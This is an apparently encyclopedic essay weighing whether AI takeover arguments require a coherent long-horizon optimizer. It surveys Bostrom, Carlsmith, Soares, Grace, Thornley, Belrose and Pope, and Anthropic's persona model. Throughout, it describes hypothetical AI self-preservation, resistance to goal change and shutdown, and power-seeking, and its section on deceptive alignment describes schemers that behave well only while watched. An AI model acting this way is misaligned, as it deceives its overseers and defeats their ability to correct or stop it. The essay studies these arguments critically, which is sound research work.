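# Whether AI takeover arguments require a coherent long-horizon optimizer

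## What the takeover argument claims and where coherence enters it

An AI takeover happens when AI systems, or people acting through them, gain control over humanity's future that others cannot reverse. Nobody has seen one, so the case for taking it seriously rests on an argument about what very capable machines would have reason to do. Philosophers had worked out most of that argument before today's language models existed, and much of their writing imagines a single machine pursuing one goal over a long period. Current models do not look much like that, and people disagree about how much of the argument still applies to them.

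In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which a planner that has had one goal for years behaves well while it is weak, because its developers would otherwise retrain it or switch it off. It acts on the goal once nobody can stop it. Such a planner is a coherent long-horizon optimizer, meaning that it has stable goals about the distant future, acts consistently on them and chooses plans by how well they serve them. By contrast, a chatbot might argue for a wealth tax with one user and against it with the next, keep no memory of either conversation, and give a third answer if the question were worded differently. It does not appear to be a coherent long-horizon optimizer. Evidence that real models resemble the chatbot is good news if takeover arguments work only for coherent long-horizon optimizers, but it may not be if they also work for systems that fit this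 definition much more loosely.

### The argument in premises

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known form. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the book's argument as a set of premises, three of which support the conclusion about takeover. First, a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field) would have the means to control everything on earth, including people. Second, the orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so we cannot assume that a superintelligence would have humane ones. Third, whatever its final goals, a superintelligence would probably also have certain intermediate goals.

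The name for that last claim is instrumental convergence: power and resources help with most goals, so agents with very different goals would seek them. The usual list of such intermediate aims includes staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, and having better technology and more resources. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, give the example of an AI that only wants to prove theorems. It could still use money, to hire research assistants or pay for computers. (Some researchers have tried to prove versions of the claim mathematically, and Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes how far the proofs reach.)

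Bostrom (2012) assumes some coherence when he argues, in *The Superintelligent Will*, that an agent would protect its own existence. He supposes that the agent has "some final goal that extends some way into the future", which it can do more to achieve if it still exists later. Without such a goal, the agent lacks this reason to survive. Bostrom derives the stability of goals instead of assuming it. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to stop anyone from changing them. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that adopts a new goal so that trading partners will trust it. But the derivation only applies to an agent that already looks ahead. It explains why a forward-looking planner would stay coherent, but not how a system would become one.

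Software can copy itself, so the goal does not have to stay in one machine. Bostrom thinks the survival of a particular copy might matter less to such agents than the survival of the goal. In *Superintelligence* he imagines an AI that is indifferent to its own shutdown because it expects the programmers to build a successor with much the same aims.

Bostrom's scenario also gives the machine a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate everyone else if it chooses. Most of the dispute about goals concerns whether a machine with this advantage would use it. The advantage also depends on the competition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that could have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today.

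The version that Thorstad treats as a leading formulation comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it:

1. By 2070 people will be able to build, at a price they can afford, AI systems with three properties. They beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy, hacking or persuasion. They make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for those objectives.
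2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so on some inputs but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will meet such inputs and seek power, doing more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow, in total, until practically all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
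6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Premise 5 is that takeover happens, and premise 6 is a judgement about how bad it would be. Carlsmith first estimated the probability that all the premises are true at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

This version requires much less of the AI system than Bostrom's does. Carlsmith explicitly does not assume that the system maximises expected utility or plans all the time. Its objectives need not be long-term or constant across circumstances, and it could consist of many simpler parts, none of which plans alone. He also puts less weight than other writers on one actor coming to dominate the world, and the power-seeking in premise 5 is the total across many systems. Premise 4 requires objectives that go wrong on some of the inputs a system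 actually receives, so it does not automatically exclude a model whose aims shift with context.

Carlsmith cites a small experiment as evidence that the underlying tendency is real. OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The agents were rewarded only for hiding or finding, yet they learned to take control of the blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith grants that it is unclear how much planning was going on. The experiment is weak evidence about takeover, but it does suggest that a system can learn to grab resources even when its objective doesn't extend beyond the game.

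Even the lighter version requires AI systems to have goals of some sort. Bales and colleagues note that orthogonality and instrumental convergence both assume this, and write that the assumption "may deserve further scrutiny".

### What a system needs before it would seek takeover

Carlsmith later analyzed the agent in this argument in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) and *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025). He considers only takeover-seeking that makes sense from the system's own point of view, meaning that the system picks a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover, and its estimate of the odds is reasonably accurate. He thinks seven conditions must hold for this to happen. Most of the examples in the right-hand column are his.

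| Condition | What it requires | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning ability | It can search over plans, choose among them by some criterion and execute them | A thermostat |
| Behaviour driven by planning | Planning produces what it does in the case at hand | A language model that writes a decent business plan on request, without choosing its words for their effects |
| Execution coherence | Its later behaviour is consistent enough to carry out a plan it chose earlier | An agent that abandons each project when the next request arrives |
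| A search that includes takeover plans | It knows enough to see routes to takeover, and it considers them | AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, whose model of the world is a Go board |
| Concern for outcomes | Some part of its motivation is about causing results in the world | A translation program that picks the likeliest rendering, whatever readers then do with it |
| Adequate motivational horizon | The outcomes its choices aim at lie far enough ahead for power to arrive and be of use | A coding agent that cares only about a task due in ten minutes |
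| Incentives that favour takeover | Its best takeover plan beats its best alternative | A power-grid controller that wrongly cuts off one town but ranks every grab for power very low |

Some of these conditions are easier to meet than they sound. Execution coherence is a modest requirement. Carlsmith's example of failing it is a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and doesn't, but many people who fail in this way still finish degrees. Nor does a system have to value outcomes for their own sake. It might care only about acting as some imagined judge would approve, but if the judge would approve of it bringing about a certain result, power becomes useful for doing so.

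The condition on search can fail in two ways. Someone fetching you a coffee never considers conquering the world to make sure you get it, and would dismiss the idea if it came up. A sociopath without guilt might never think of robbing the old man next door, even though the robbery would be worth it to him. The person fetching coffee remains safe if someone suggests the plan, but the sociopath does not.

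Carlsmith thought in 2025 that existing AI agents already had planning ability, behaviour driven by planning, execution coherence and concern for outcomes, "at least in weak forms". He found the conditions on search and horizon harder to judge. He expects developers to work toward most of the conditions, because a system needs most of them to run a week-long coding project or a company. He thinks the part of the argument about incentives is much less clear, even for a superintelligence.

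### How far ahead, and how easily

The horizon condition has no fixed length. The system has to care about outcomes far enough ahead to cover the takeover and the time needed to use the power. If a system could seize control in a day, caring about next week might be enough. If takeover required three years of building factories and finding allies, a system that cared only about this quarter's profits would have no reason to attempt it. Whether a model is too short-sighted to want power therefore depends on how long a takeover would take as well as on how far ahead the model cares about outcomes.

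Carlsmith expects many takeover plans to need a decent amount of patience, and he calls this part of the classical argument weak. Its proponents often assume an AI that cares about the entire future of the universe. The commercial reasons for building AIs that plan support a much shorter horizon, on the order of "help this company grow over the next five years", and many useful tasks are shorter than that.

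Incentives depend on five things: how satisfied the system is with its best peaceful option, how much it values the prize, how much it dislikes what it must do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Carlsmith's illustration is an employee who could hack her company's payment system for $10 million. She has even odds of getting away with it, and success means lying, stealing and living abroad under a false name. He assumes something close to an expected-value calculation. In symbols, if one lets the dislike of the path simply subtract from the prize (he does not claim the two combine so neatly), the attempt is rational when

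p × S + (1 − p) × F > B

where p is the chance of success, S the net value of success, F the value of a failed attempt and B the value of the best alternative. At even odds the employee should steal only if success would be further above her present life than failure would be below it.

Under this formula, the AI in a famous example of Bostrom's should attempt a takeover only if it is almost certain to succeed. The AI's task is to make one paperclip, and it takes over the world to check and recheck that the paperclip exists. Suppose it is already 99.9 per cent sure, that a world with the paperclip scores 1 and a world without it scores 0, and that a failed takeover gets the paperclip destroyed. The attempt then raises the expected score only if p is above 0.999, so even a 1 per cent chance of failure makes it a bad idea.

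Carlsmith argues that people found the example plausible because the classical argument relies very heavily on the premise that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, almost certainly, and by many different routes. This is a bit stronger than assuming a decisive strategic advantage. If success is nearly certain, the AI can all but ignore what would happen if it failed. If many routes are open, it can find one that its scruples don't rule out, such as misleading people in a way that doesn't count as lying by its own definition. It then needs to see only a small benefit in having taken over, and an AI with goals about outcomes will tend to see one.

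Without that premise, the details of motivation matter. Carlsmith describes someone who wants to make a paperclip and also to spend the week with family. A month-long campaign of conquest would take away the family time, so this person would stay home even with no moral objection to conquest. His 2021 report makes the same point with money: it makes little sense for most people to devote themselves to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

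So an AI needs less coherence to take over if doing so is easy. A quick and nearly certain takeover requires little patience or persistence, while a slow and risky one requires the system to stick to a plan through setbacks and care a lot about the result. Carlsmith hopes that no single AI will ever be able to take over easily. He thinks it is harder to avoid what he calls global vulnerability, where humanity keeps its power only because AIs do not seek it or people manage to block them.

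### What "coherent" can mean

Carlsmith says one way his argument might mislead is that people may mix up weaker and stronger versions of a concept at different points in their reasoning. It is easy to make this mistake with the word "coherence."

Execution coherence, the condition in the table, means following through. Preference coherence means that a system's choices fit one consistent ranking of outcomes. A person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea lacks preference coherence, but can still follow through on making a pot of tea. Carlsmith's seven conditions don't require a complete and consistent ranking of all outcomes, although his expected-value shorthand treats the system as having a consistent ranking of the few options it compares.

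Researchers who measure models often use "coherence" in another sense, based on error incoherence, which is the share of a model's error that varies from run to run. A clock that is wrong by a random amount at every reading has high error incoherence, while one that is always five minutes slow has none. The slow clock has no goal, so low error incoherence does not by itself show that a system has one. Showing that requires evidence of goal-directedness, the degree to which steering toward particular outcomes explains what a system does.

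"Long-horizon" also has two meanings. A system's motivational horizon is how far into the future it aims to affect outcomes. Its task horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. A model might finish a day's worth of programming while aiming only to pass a test, and a person who cares deeply about his great-grandchildren might be unable to complete an afternoon's paperwork.

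A critic can be right that a model lacks preference coherence because it contradicts itself about what it prefers, while a defender is also right that it has execution coherence because it finished a week-long coding project. Neither observation is evidence of the model's motivational horizon.

Some writers hold that an AI skilled at long tasks will also have lasting goals. Others reply that trained models have no settled goal that power would serve, or that people aided by short-term AI could match a long-term planner. Still others think an AI would only need to outdo human institutions, or that the long-term goal could belong to the person whose instructions it follows.

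## The view that skill at long tasks brings lasting goals with it

An AI that ran a company for five years would lose suppliers, face lawsuits and see its best product go out of fashion. To succeed anyway, it would have to keep finding new ways to reach the same result. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of AI takeover, argues in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that doing this is more or less what it means to want something. If he is right, developers who keep making AI better at long tasks, as they are trying hard to do, would end up giving it lasting goals even if they never intended to.

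### What it takes to finish a long task

Soares says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about what goes on inside the AI. A good chess program wants checkmate in this sense because it gets there however you play. In another example, which he borrows from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, a blender throws out the oranges you gave it, crawls off to find apples and plugs itself back in. You might start to wonder whether that blender wants to blend apples, though nobody thinks this of an ordinary one.

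The argument is that long real-world tasks run into unforeseen obstacles. A system that picked a new target at every obstacle would rarely reach its original one, so a system that reliably finishes such tasks must keep returning to its target. In 2023 some people took comfort from the fact that language models didn't seem to want much, while others complained that the models couldn't carry out a large engineering project. Soares thinks both groups were observing the same fact about the models.

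Models have become much better at long tasks since then, and developers train for it directly, using reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. This training strengthens whatever behaviour led to a good result, and a model that gives up at the first error message scores nothing. There is also a little evidence that persistence and similar traits matter. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) built simple tests of such traits and compared models' scores on them with their scores on SWE-Bench, a collection of real software problems. One test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated with SWE-Bench at 0.95, and three other tests correlated at more than 0.8. These results are preliminary. Better models are better at most things, so one would expect high correlations even if adaptability did nothing special for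 long tasks.

Soares also claims, with what he admits is even less argument, that the AI has to pursue something robustly, but not necessarily what its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and they ended up wanting good food, warmth and admiring friends. Pursuing those things went along with leaving descendants at the time, but it does so less reliably now that people have birth control. An AI might likewise end up with wants that matched its training target only in training. By then it would also be very good at getting around obstacles, including people trying to switch it off.

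Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument in their 2025 book. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile reply, the book's central thesis is that AIs trained by roughly today's methods would have preferences very unlike ours and, once more powerful than people, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The reply objects that the book offers no theory that data could refute. The same worry applies to the behaviourist definition of wanting. If finishing a long task is enough to show that a system wants something, no long task could count against the claim. A more informative test would be whether a system that persists at the tasks people give it also pursues the same outcomes when nobody has asked it to.

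A builder might work through planning disputes and two winters to finish your house, yet not care what happens to it once you have paid him. Soares's argument applies to the builder up to the day he finishes. Of Carlsmith's conditions, it supports execution coherence and concern for outcomes well, and the idea that planning drives what the system does fairly well. It supports a motivational horizon no longer than the task. That could still be a problem, since a five-year task might leave plenty of time to gain power and use it. But the argument does not require one consistent ranking of all outcomes, and Soares writes that an AI can be partly goal-oriented without being maximally so.

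It also matters whether the model itself wants the result or only the larger system does. Suppose a program repeatedly asks a language model how to get past the latest obstacle to some result, then carries out the answers. The model might have no goal beyond answering each question well. The model and the program together would keep returning to the result, so they would count as wanting it, but the goal would be written in a line of text that somebody can edit. Someone who hopes that long tasks won't bring dangerous goals can point to systems like this without disagreeing with anything Soares said.

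A critical review published with the post lists three other ways to avoid takeover. An AI could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, and integrity could take priority when the two conflict. The way it wants things might not generalize to treachery in unfamiliar situations. Or people could stay in the loop and decline to build systems that pursue long-term goals alone, although the reviewer acknowledges the economic pressure against this. All three are compatible with Soares's main claim, but they are reasons to doubt that an AI that wants things must also find takeover worth attempting, which is a question about incentives in Carlsmith's scheme.

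### The money pump

An older argument is meant to establish a more exact conclusion from fewer assumptions. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money and get nothing in return. A very capable agent would avoid this, so it would end up maximising expected utility, which means giving each outcome a number, weighting the numbers by probability and choosing the option with the highest total.

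Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, strongly enough in each case to pay 1 for the swap. It starts with A. It pays 1 to swap A for C, then 1 to swap C for B, then 1 to swap B for A. It now has A again and is 3 poorer. If the agent has 300 to spend, a trader can repeat the cycle a hundred times.

No agent that values things by consistent numbers could fall for this. Write u(A) for the value of having A, in the same units as the fee. To accept all three swaps the agent would need

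u(C) − 1 > u(A)

u(B) − 1 > u(C)

u(A) − 1 > u(B)

and adding these together gives −3 > 0, which is impossible.

The pump works on an agent that considers each offer separately, but it can fail against one that plans ahead. If the agent knows that these three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the trading, it can work backward. It would pay to swap B for A, so trading C for B would leave it with A, and it prefers C to A. It will therefore stop at C, having paid 1 for something it prefers to what it had. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore sets a stricter standard in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). An otherwise rational agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. Exploiting an agent that plans ahead takes a more carefully designed sequence of offers than the one above.

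Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that even if some such argument works and advanced AIs do maximise expected utility, we would still know nothing about how they behave. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates his objection with a creature that just twitches on the ground. We can define a utility function that gives 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does, given the whole history of the world so far, and 0 if it does anything else. The creature maximises this function perfectly. We can do the same for any behaviour, so knowing that something maximises some utility function doesn't rule out any behaviour. Paying to end up back where you started isn't always a mistake either. People pay to fly to Paris and then pay again to fly home without being exploited.

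The argument from coherence to power-seeking also needs the premise that the AI cares about ordinary outcomes, such as how much money there is next year. Soares in effect argues for that premise, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of coherence.

### Pressure toward coherence

Katja Grace, who wrote her reply for the research group AI Impacts, grants that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour. But she thinks this is the wrong question, because coherence could make some behaviours much more likely than others without making any impossible.

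She also argues that an AI can look coherent from outside and still have a reason to change. Her example is an assistant that buys you a gym membership for $5 a week, agrees to an upgrade that adds morning classes for $7, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. You now pay $6 and can't go to the morning classes. One could invent a utility function that ranks this exact series of purchases highest. But if the assistant actually acts on preferences for your having a gym, a better gym and more money, and weighs them differently each time it compares them, it is wasting money by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change.

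Suppose two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second couple to drive off eventually, once they agree.

Grace describes three routes by which this pressure could act on an AI. The AI might revise its own preferences. Its designers, or a training process that selects for success, might make it more consistent. More coherent systems might also outcompete it. She works out only the first in any detail, but the second looks more relevant to present methods, because training that scores a model by results penalizes strategies that keep returning to where they started, whether or not the model notices its own inconsistency.

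Grace guesses that a more coherent AI would usually be more goal-directed too. Becoming more coherent should leave its preferences similar to what they were, but with less conflict between them. For example, a creature that will trade a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to acquire an unrelated desire. Very few ways of becoming coherent would lead to the twitching creature. Reducing conflict also reduces wasted effort, just as a company gets further with one plan than by cycling through three chief executives with different plans.

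This is a plausible argument for a tendency, but Grace does not know how strong the pressure is. Hundreds of thousands of years have not made people coherent, and we still make inconsistent choices between gambles in the Allais paradox, a standard problem in decision theory. She also leaves open whether an incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. The agent in the money pump approved of every swap. The pressure has little effect on a system with nothing like preferences, though the system's makers might still want to fix it.

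The pressure acts first on preference coherence, which is not one of Carlsmith's conditions for takeover-seeking. It might help with execution coherence, since an agent that stops working against itself will get further with its plans. It doesn't affect the motivational horizon, because an AI that cares only about the next ten minutes can still rank the possible states within them consistently. Even if Grace is right, the pressure would make a system only somewhat more goal-directed, still far from the planner in *Superintelligence*.

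### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to an earlier step in the money-pump argument. Writers on AI risk often refer to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk following a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no such theorems exist.

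The best-known candidate is a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. An agent's choices fit expected utility maximisation if and only if its preferences over gambles meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent finds at least one of them at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
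- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of Z into both.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some mix of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mix of them.

The theorem involves no sure losses or trades. Connecting it to exploitation requires a separate money-pump argument for each condition, and those arguments rest on assumptions. Thornley also examines the other results usually cited. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

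Thornley thinks an advanced agent could do without the completeness condition. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. Many people still wouldn't have a preference, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

A gap in an agent's preferences allows a money pump but doesn't force the agent into one. Suppose you hold the egg and a dollar. You swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg without the dollar, since you have no preference between the options in either swap. You have lost a dollar for nothing, but no preference forced you to make the second swap. Thornley's agent avoids the loss by never choosing an option it likes strictly less than one it has already turned down. It turned down the egg with the dollar, so it won't take the egg alone, and it keeps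 the album. Thornley shows that this policy protects the agent against every money pump for completeness and never makes it act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows what offers are coming and that it can reason backward from them.

The policy does not help the agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, because its strict preferences are not transitive. Thornley concludes that capable agents could have gaps, and an agent with gaps does not maximise expected utility. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to such an agent either.

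*Why Not Subagents?* credits Soares with a reply that treats an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee. Each member has consistent preferences and can veto any trade. Suppose one member cares only about eggs and the other only about albums, and a coin toss will decide whether a dealer offers two eggs for an album or two albums for an egg. The album member would veto the first offer, and the egg member would veto the second. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever comes up, each expects to gain half an item (½ × 2 − ½ × 1). A committee that keeps making deals like this ends up trading eggs against albums at a fixed rate, and then it has no gap. This leaves open whether a trained model would contain anything able to make such deals.

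Thornley's policy also requires some foresight. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents*, a defender of a similar rule accepts that the agent has to recognise when two trades form a sequence. A short-sighted agent with gaps in its preferences could miss a gain it would have liked, which might give it or its developers a reason to fill those gaps.

Thornley seems right that the theorems don't prove what people took them to prove. This matters a lot only if the takeover argument needs an ideal agent. An agent that can't rank an egg against an album may still strictly prefer controlling the bank to not controlling it. Thornley's agent remembers what it turned down, thinks several moves ahead and sticks to a policy, so if anything it does rather well on execution coherence.

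### Performing well in order to keep a goal

Neither argument explains why an AI would care about anything beyond the end of its task. The theory of deceptive alignment offers a possible explanation. A deceptively aligned model behaves as its developers want because doing so serves some other goal it has. Carlsmith calls such models schemers and discusses them at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023).

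A model in training might come to care about how many trees there will be in Canada in a hundred years. If it understands that it is in training, and that bad answers would lead training to change it, perhaps so much that it no longer cares about trees, then the best way for it to help the trees is to answer well. Training then puts little pressure on the goal to change. The model would give the same answers if it cared about paperclips or statues instead. A model that cares only about the current conversation has no such reason to protect its future goals, so it scores well only if its current goal happens to call for good answers. Training could therefore preserve almost any long-term goal, but only a narrow range of short-term ones.

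This argument is important to the case because it bears directly on the horizon condition, but it assumes quite a lot. The model must already have a goal that reaches past its training, understand its situation, and be right that good behaviour will protect the goal. Carlsmith includes this last condition as a proviso in his statement of the argument. Like Bostrom's derivation of goal stability, the argument does more to explain how a long-term goal would survive than how it would arise. The goal must also stay the same across a great many separate training examples. The model doesn't have to rank every possible outcome, but it has to be closer to a coherent long-horizon optimizer than Soares's argument requires.

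According to the counting argument, we should expect training to produce a schemer because many different long-term goals would lead a model to score well, and few other kinds of goal would. Belrose and Pope (2024) respond in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by using the same reasoning to prove something false.

Their example is a network that learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power of 100 million ways to assign a sum to every pair. The network trains on 992 problems. Almost every assignment that gets those 992 right gives nonsense on the rest, and the share that gets even half of the unseen problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Counting the assignments suggests that the network should fail on new problems, but networks did learn to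 generalise in the experiment the example comes from, by Caballero and colleagues.

Training can also reach the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data, and found some that were almost perfect on the training data but no better than chance on the rest. Their settings were often close to those of the good networks, but ordinary training did not settle on them and reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on unseen data.

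Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should treat possibilities as equally likely when one has no reason to favour any. A later post, *Counting arguments in AI safety*, uses a puzzle by Bertrand to illustrate the problem with this rule. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Likewise, "a random goal" is not well defined until someone describes how training picks goals.

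A commenter on that post objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the possibilities on almost any measure. The post's author replied that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for a creature as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution often produces legs. The author still thinks that counting provides some evidence, but less the further the count is from how training works. This seems more reasonable than the "no evidence" in Belrose and Pope's title. Carlsmith relies more on what he calls a hazy version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight. He admits that this version is not especially principled.

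Belrose and Pope also doubt that models have goals in the required sense. On their view, an AI learns a collection of habits that different contexts set off, and "goal" is our name for a pattern in its behaviour. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many possible operation plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit and picks the one with the lowest risk. With enough plans to choose from, it would find flukes in the scoring, such as a plan in which staff clean the operating room for ever and nobody operates, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers. The example is a good reason not to assume that a system with an objective somewhere inside it will pursue that objective with determination. But this planner never learns from what happens to its plans, whereas reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards a model for what works, so the example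 is weaker evidence about models trained that way.

The parody is limited because an addition network that has merely memorised its training problems fails on new ones. A schemer would do well on new problems too, as long as it thought that its developers were still checking. Evidence that training finds networks which do well on unseen data therefore doesn't show how often it finds schemers. Belrose and Pope make a separate, brief argument that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely on a subtle sign that it could now succeed. If this argument holds up, it would count against schemers directly, without anyone having to count goals.

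## The view that trained models have no settled goal for power to serve

If a trained model is a collection of habits triggered by different situations, as Belrose and Pope suspect, it may not pursue any one goal long enough for power to be useful. Katja Grace made a version of this argument in 2022 by closely examining the word "goal-directed". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made another in January 2026, based on what his researchers had seen in their own models, though neither he nor Grace concludes that advanced AI would be safe.

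### Weakly goal-directed systems

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists gaps in the standard argument, the first of which is about goals. People give several reasons to expect goal-directed AI: it would sell well, training might produce it by accident, and incoherent systems might become more coherent. They fear it because of instrumental convergence. Grace doubts that "goal-directed" means the same thing in the reasons for expecting such AI as in the reason for fearing it.

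The fear makes sense for a utility maximiser. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but if both projects might fail for lack of energy, each has a reason to take the other's supply.

No physical system is a perfect utility maximiser, because the calculations are intractable. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for any real system that pushes toward an outcome without being a perfect maximiser, and she places these systems on a scale. An ordinary thermostat is at the bottom, and a cleverer one might also control the windows. Much further up is a system that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading your house, buying research, influencing your culture and building a mining empire. Grace thinks people may not be very far along this scale, but are already far enough to be alarming.

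A "weak pseudo-agent" is less like a maximiser than people are. Her example is a machine that runs on a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". With enough of them it could reliably tidy your house, but it wouldn't look for new ways to do so and would have no use for money. Nothing would push it to become more coherent unless some of its reflexes happened to act on its own thinking.

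Companies have a reason to want more agency than this, because an AI that can work out its own strategy saves them from paying a person to do it. But if strong maximisers cause harm whenever their objective is slightly wrong, they will also cause smaller harms that put customers off. Grace therefore expects the market to favour a middling level of agency, though probably more than would be best for society, since some of the harm falls on other people. She imagines AIs that try to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting, but don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because nobody designed them to behave like that.

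Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, make the case for AI danger without mentioning utility maximisation. They call a system goal-directed if it achieves some objective fairly reliably, and they think the danger depends on how hard the objective is. They agree that an AI could safely drive a car from one place to another. But a system that reliably achieves something humanity has so far failed to achieve must find new and strange ways to do it, and they think most of those ways include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expect people to keep asking for harder things. For example, an AI that places adverts well might win an election without endangering anyone, but winning becomes harder once the other party has one too.

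This is a good reply to the example of the tidying machine, which could never cure a disease that had defeated every doctor. The inference from "new" to "dangerous" is weaker. AlphaGo found moves that surprised professional players, but it could only choose among moves in Go. A difficult task leads a system to try to gain money or influence only if its search includes such plans, which is one of Carlsmith's conditions. Jenner and Treutlein admit that they rely on intuition to judge which objectives are hard enough to be dangerous.

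### A force and a bar

Grace argued in 2021 that coherence arguments imply some pressure toward goal-directedness. In 2022 she added that any such pressure has a finite strength. A rock is not goal-directed enough to cause a disaster, and she supposes that a perfect maximiser would be. The threshold is somewhere in between, and nobody knows where. Showing that the pressure exists doesn't show that it will push AI systems past that threshold by any particular date.

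The pressure might not even push them steadily in that direction. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It now prefers apples to bananas, values bananas, oranges and pears equally, and prefers pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace guesses that changes like this are rarer than real improvements. They would also matter less to an AI that could revise itself thousands of times and stop only when it found nothing left to fix.

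Jenner and Treutlein ask whether humanity ever reaches a safe position, not how soon disaster might come. If developers keep building AI for harder objectives, they will eventually pass any fixed threshold unless they find a way to make such systems safe. This answers Grace only if the date doesn't matter, but a weak pressure might give people another twenty years to work on safety, which would be very valuable.

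Like Carlsmith, Grace doubts there is much demand for AI with very long-term goals, since people seldom plan a hundred years ahead. Jenner and Treutlein reply that goals spanning a few years are dangerous enough, because they think an AI able to take over could do so in less than a year.

### Characters learned from human writing

Grace guessed that the systems of 2022 were closer to the reflex machine than to a maximiser. Amodei gives a richer picture in *The Adolescence of Technology*, beginning with the pessimists' account of how training could produce a desire for power. In this account, developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug, and gaining power helps with many of them. The model generalises this lesson and either comes to like power or predictably reasons its way to seeking it. It then treats the real world as one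 more task.

Amodei thinks people have mistaken this argument for a proof. After more than a decade of working with AI systems, he distrusts predictions from first principles about how training will generalise. He objects in particular to the assumption that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from the human writing they first train on, and later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so it doesn't have to work out the method from the goal alone. For example, a model that has learned to write software the way a conscientious engineer does may never treat seizing a data centre as a way to finish on time.

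Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), also at Anthropic, set out this account in more detail in *The Persona Selection Model*. A language model first learns to predict how a text continues. Suppose a woman in a story asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story well, the model needs some grasp of what each of them wants, so it becomes good at simulating characters. Developers then train it on conversations in which a character called the Assistant gives good answers, and this training refines what the Assistant is like. Users are mostly talking to that character.

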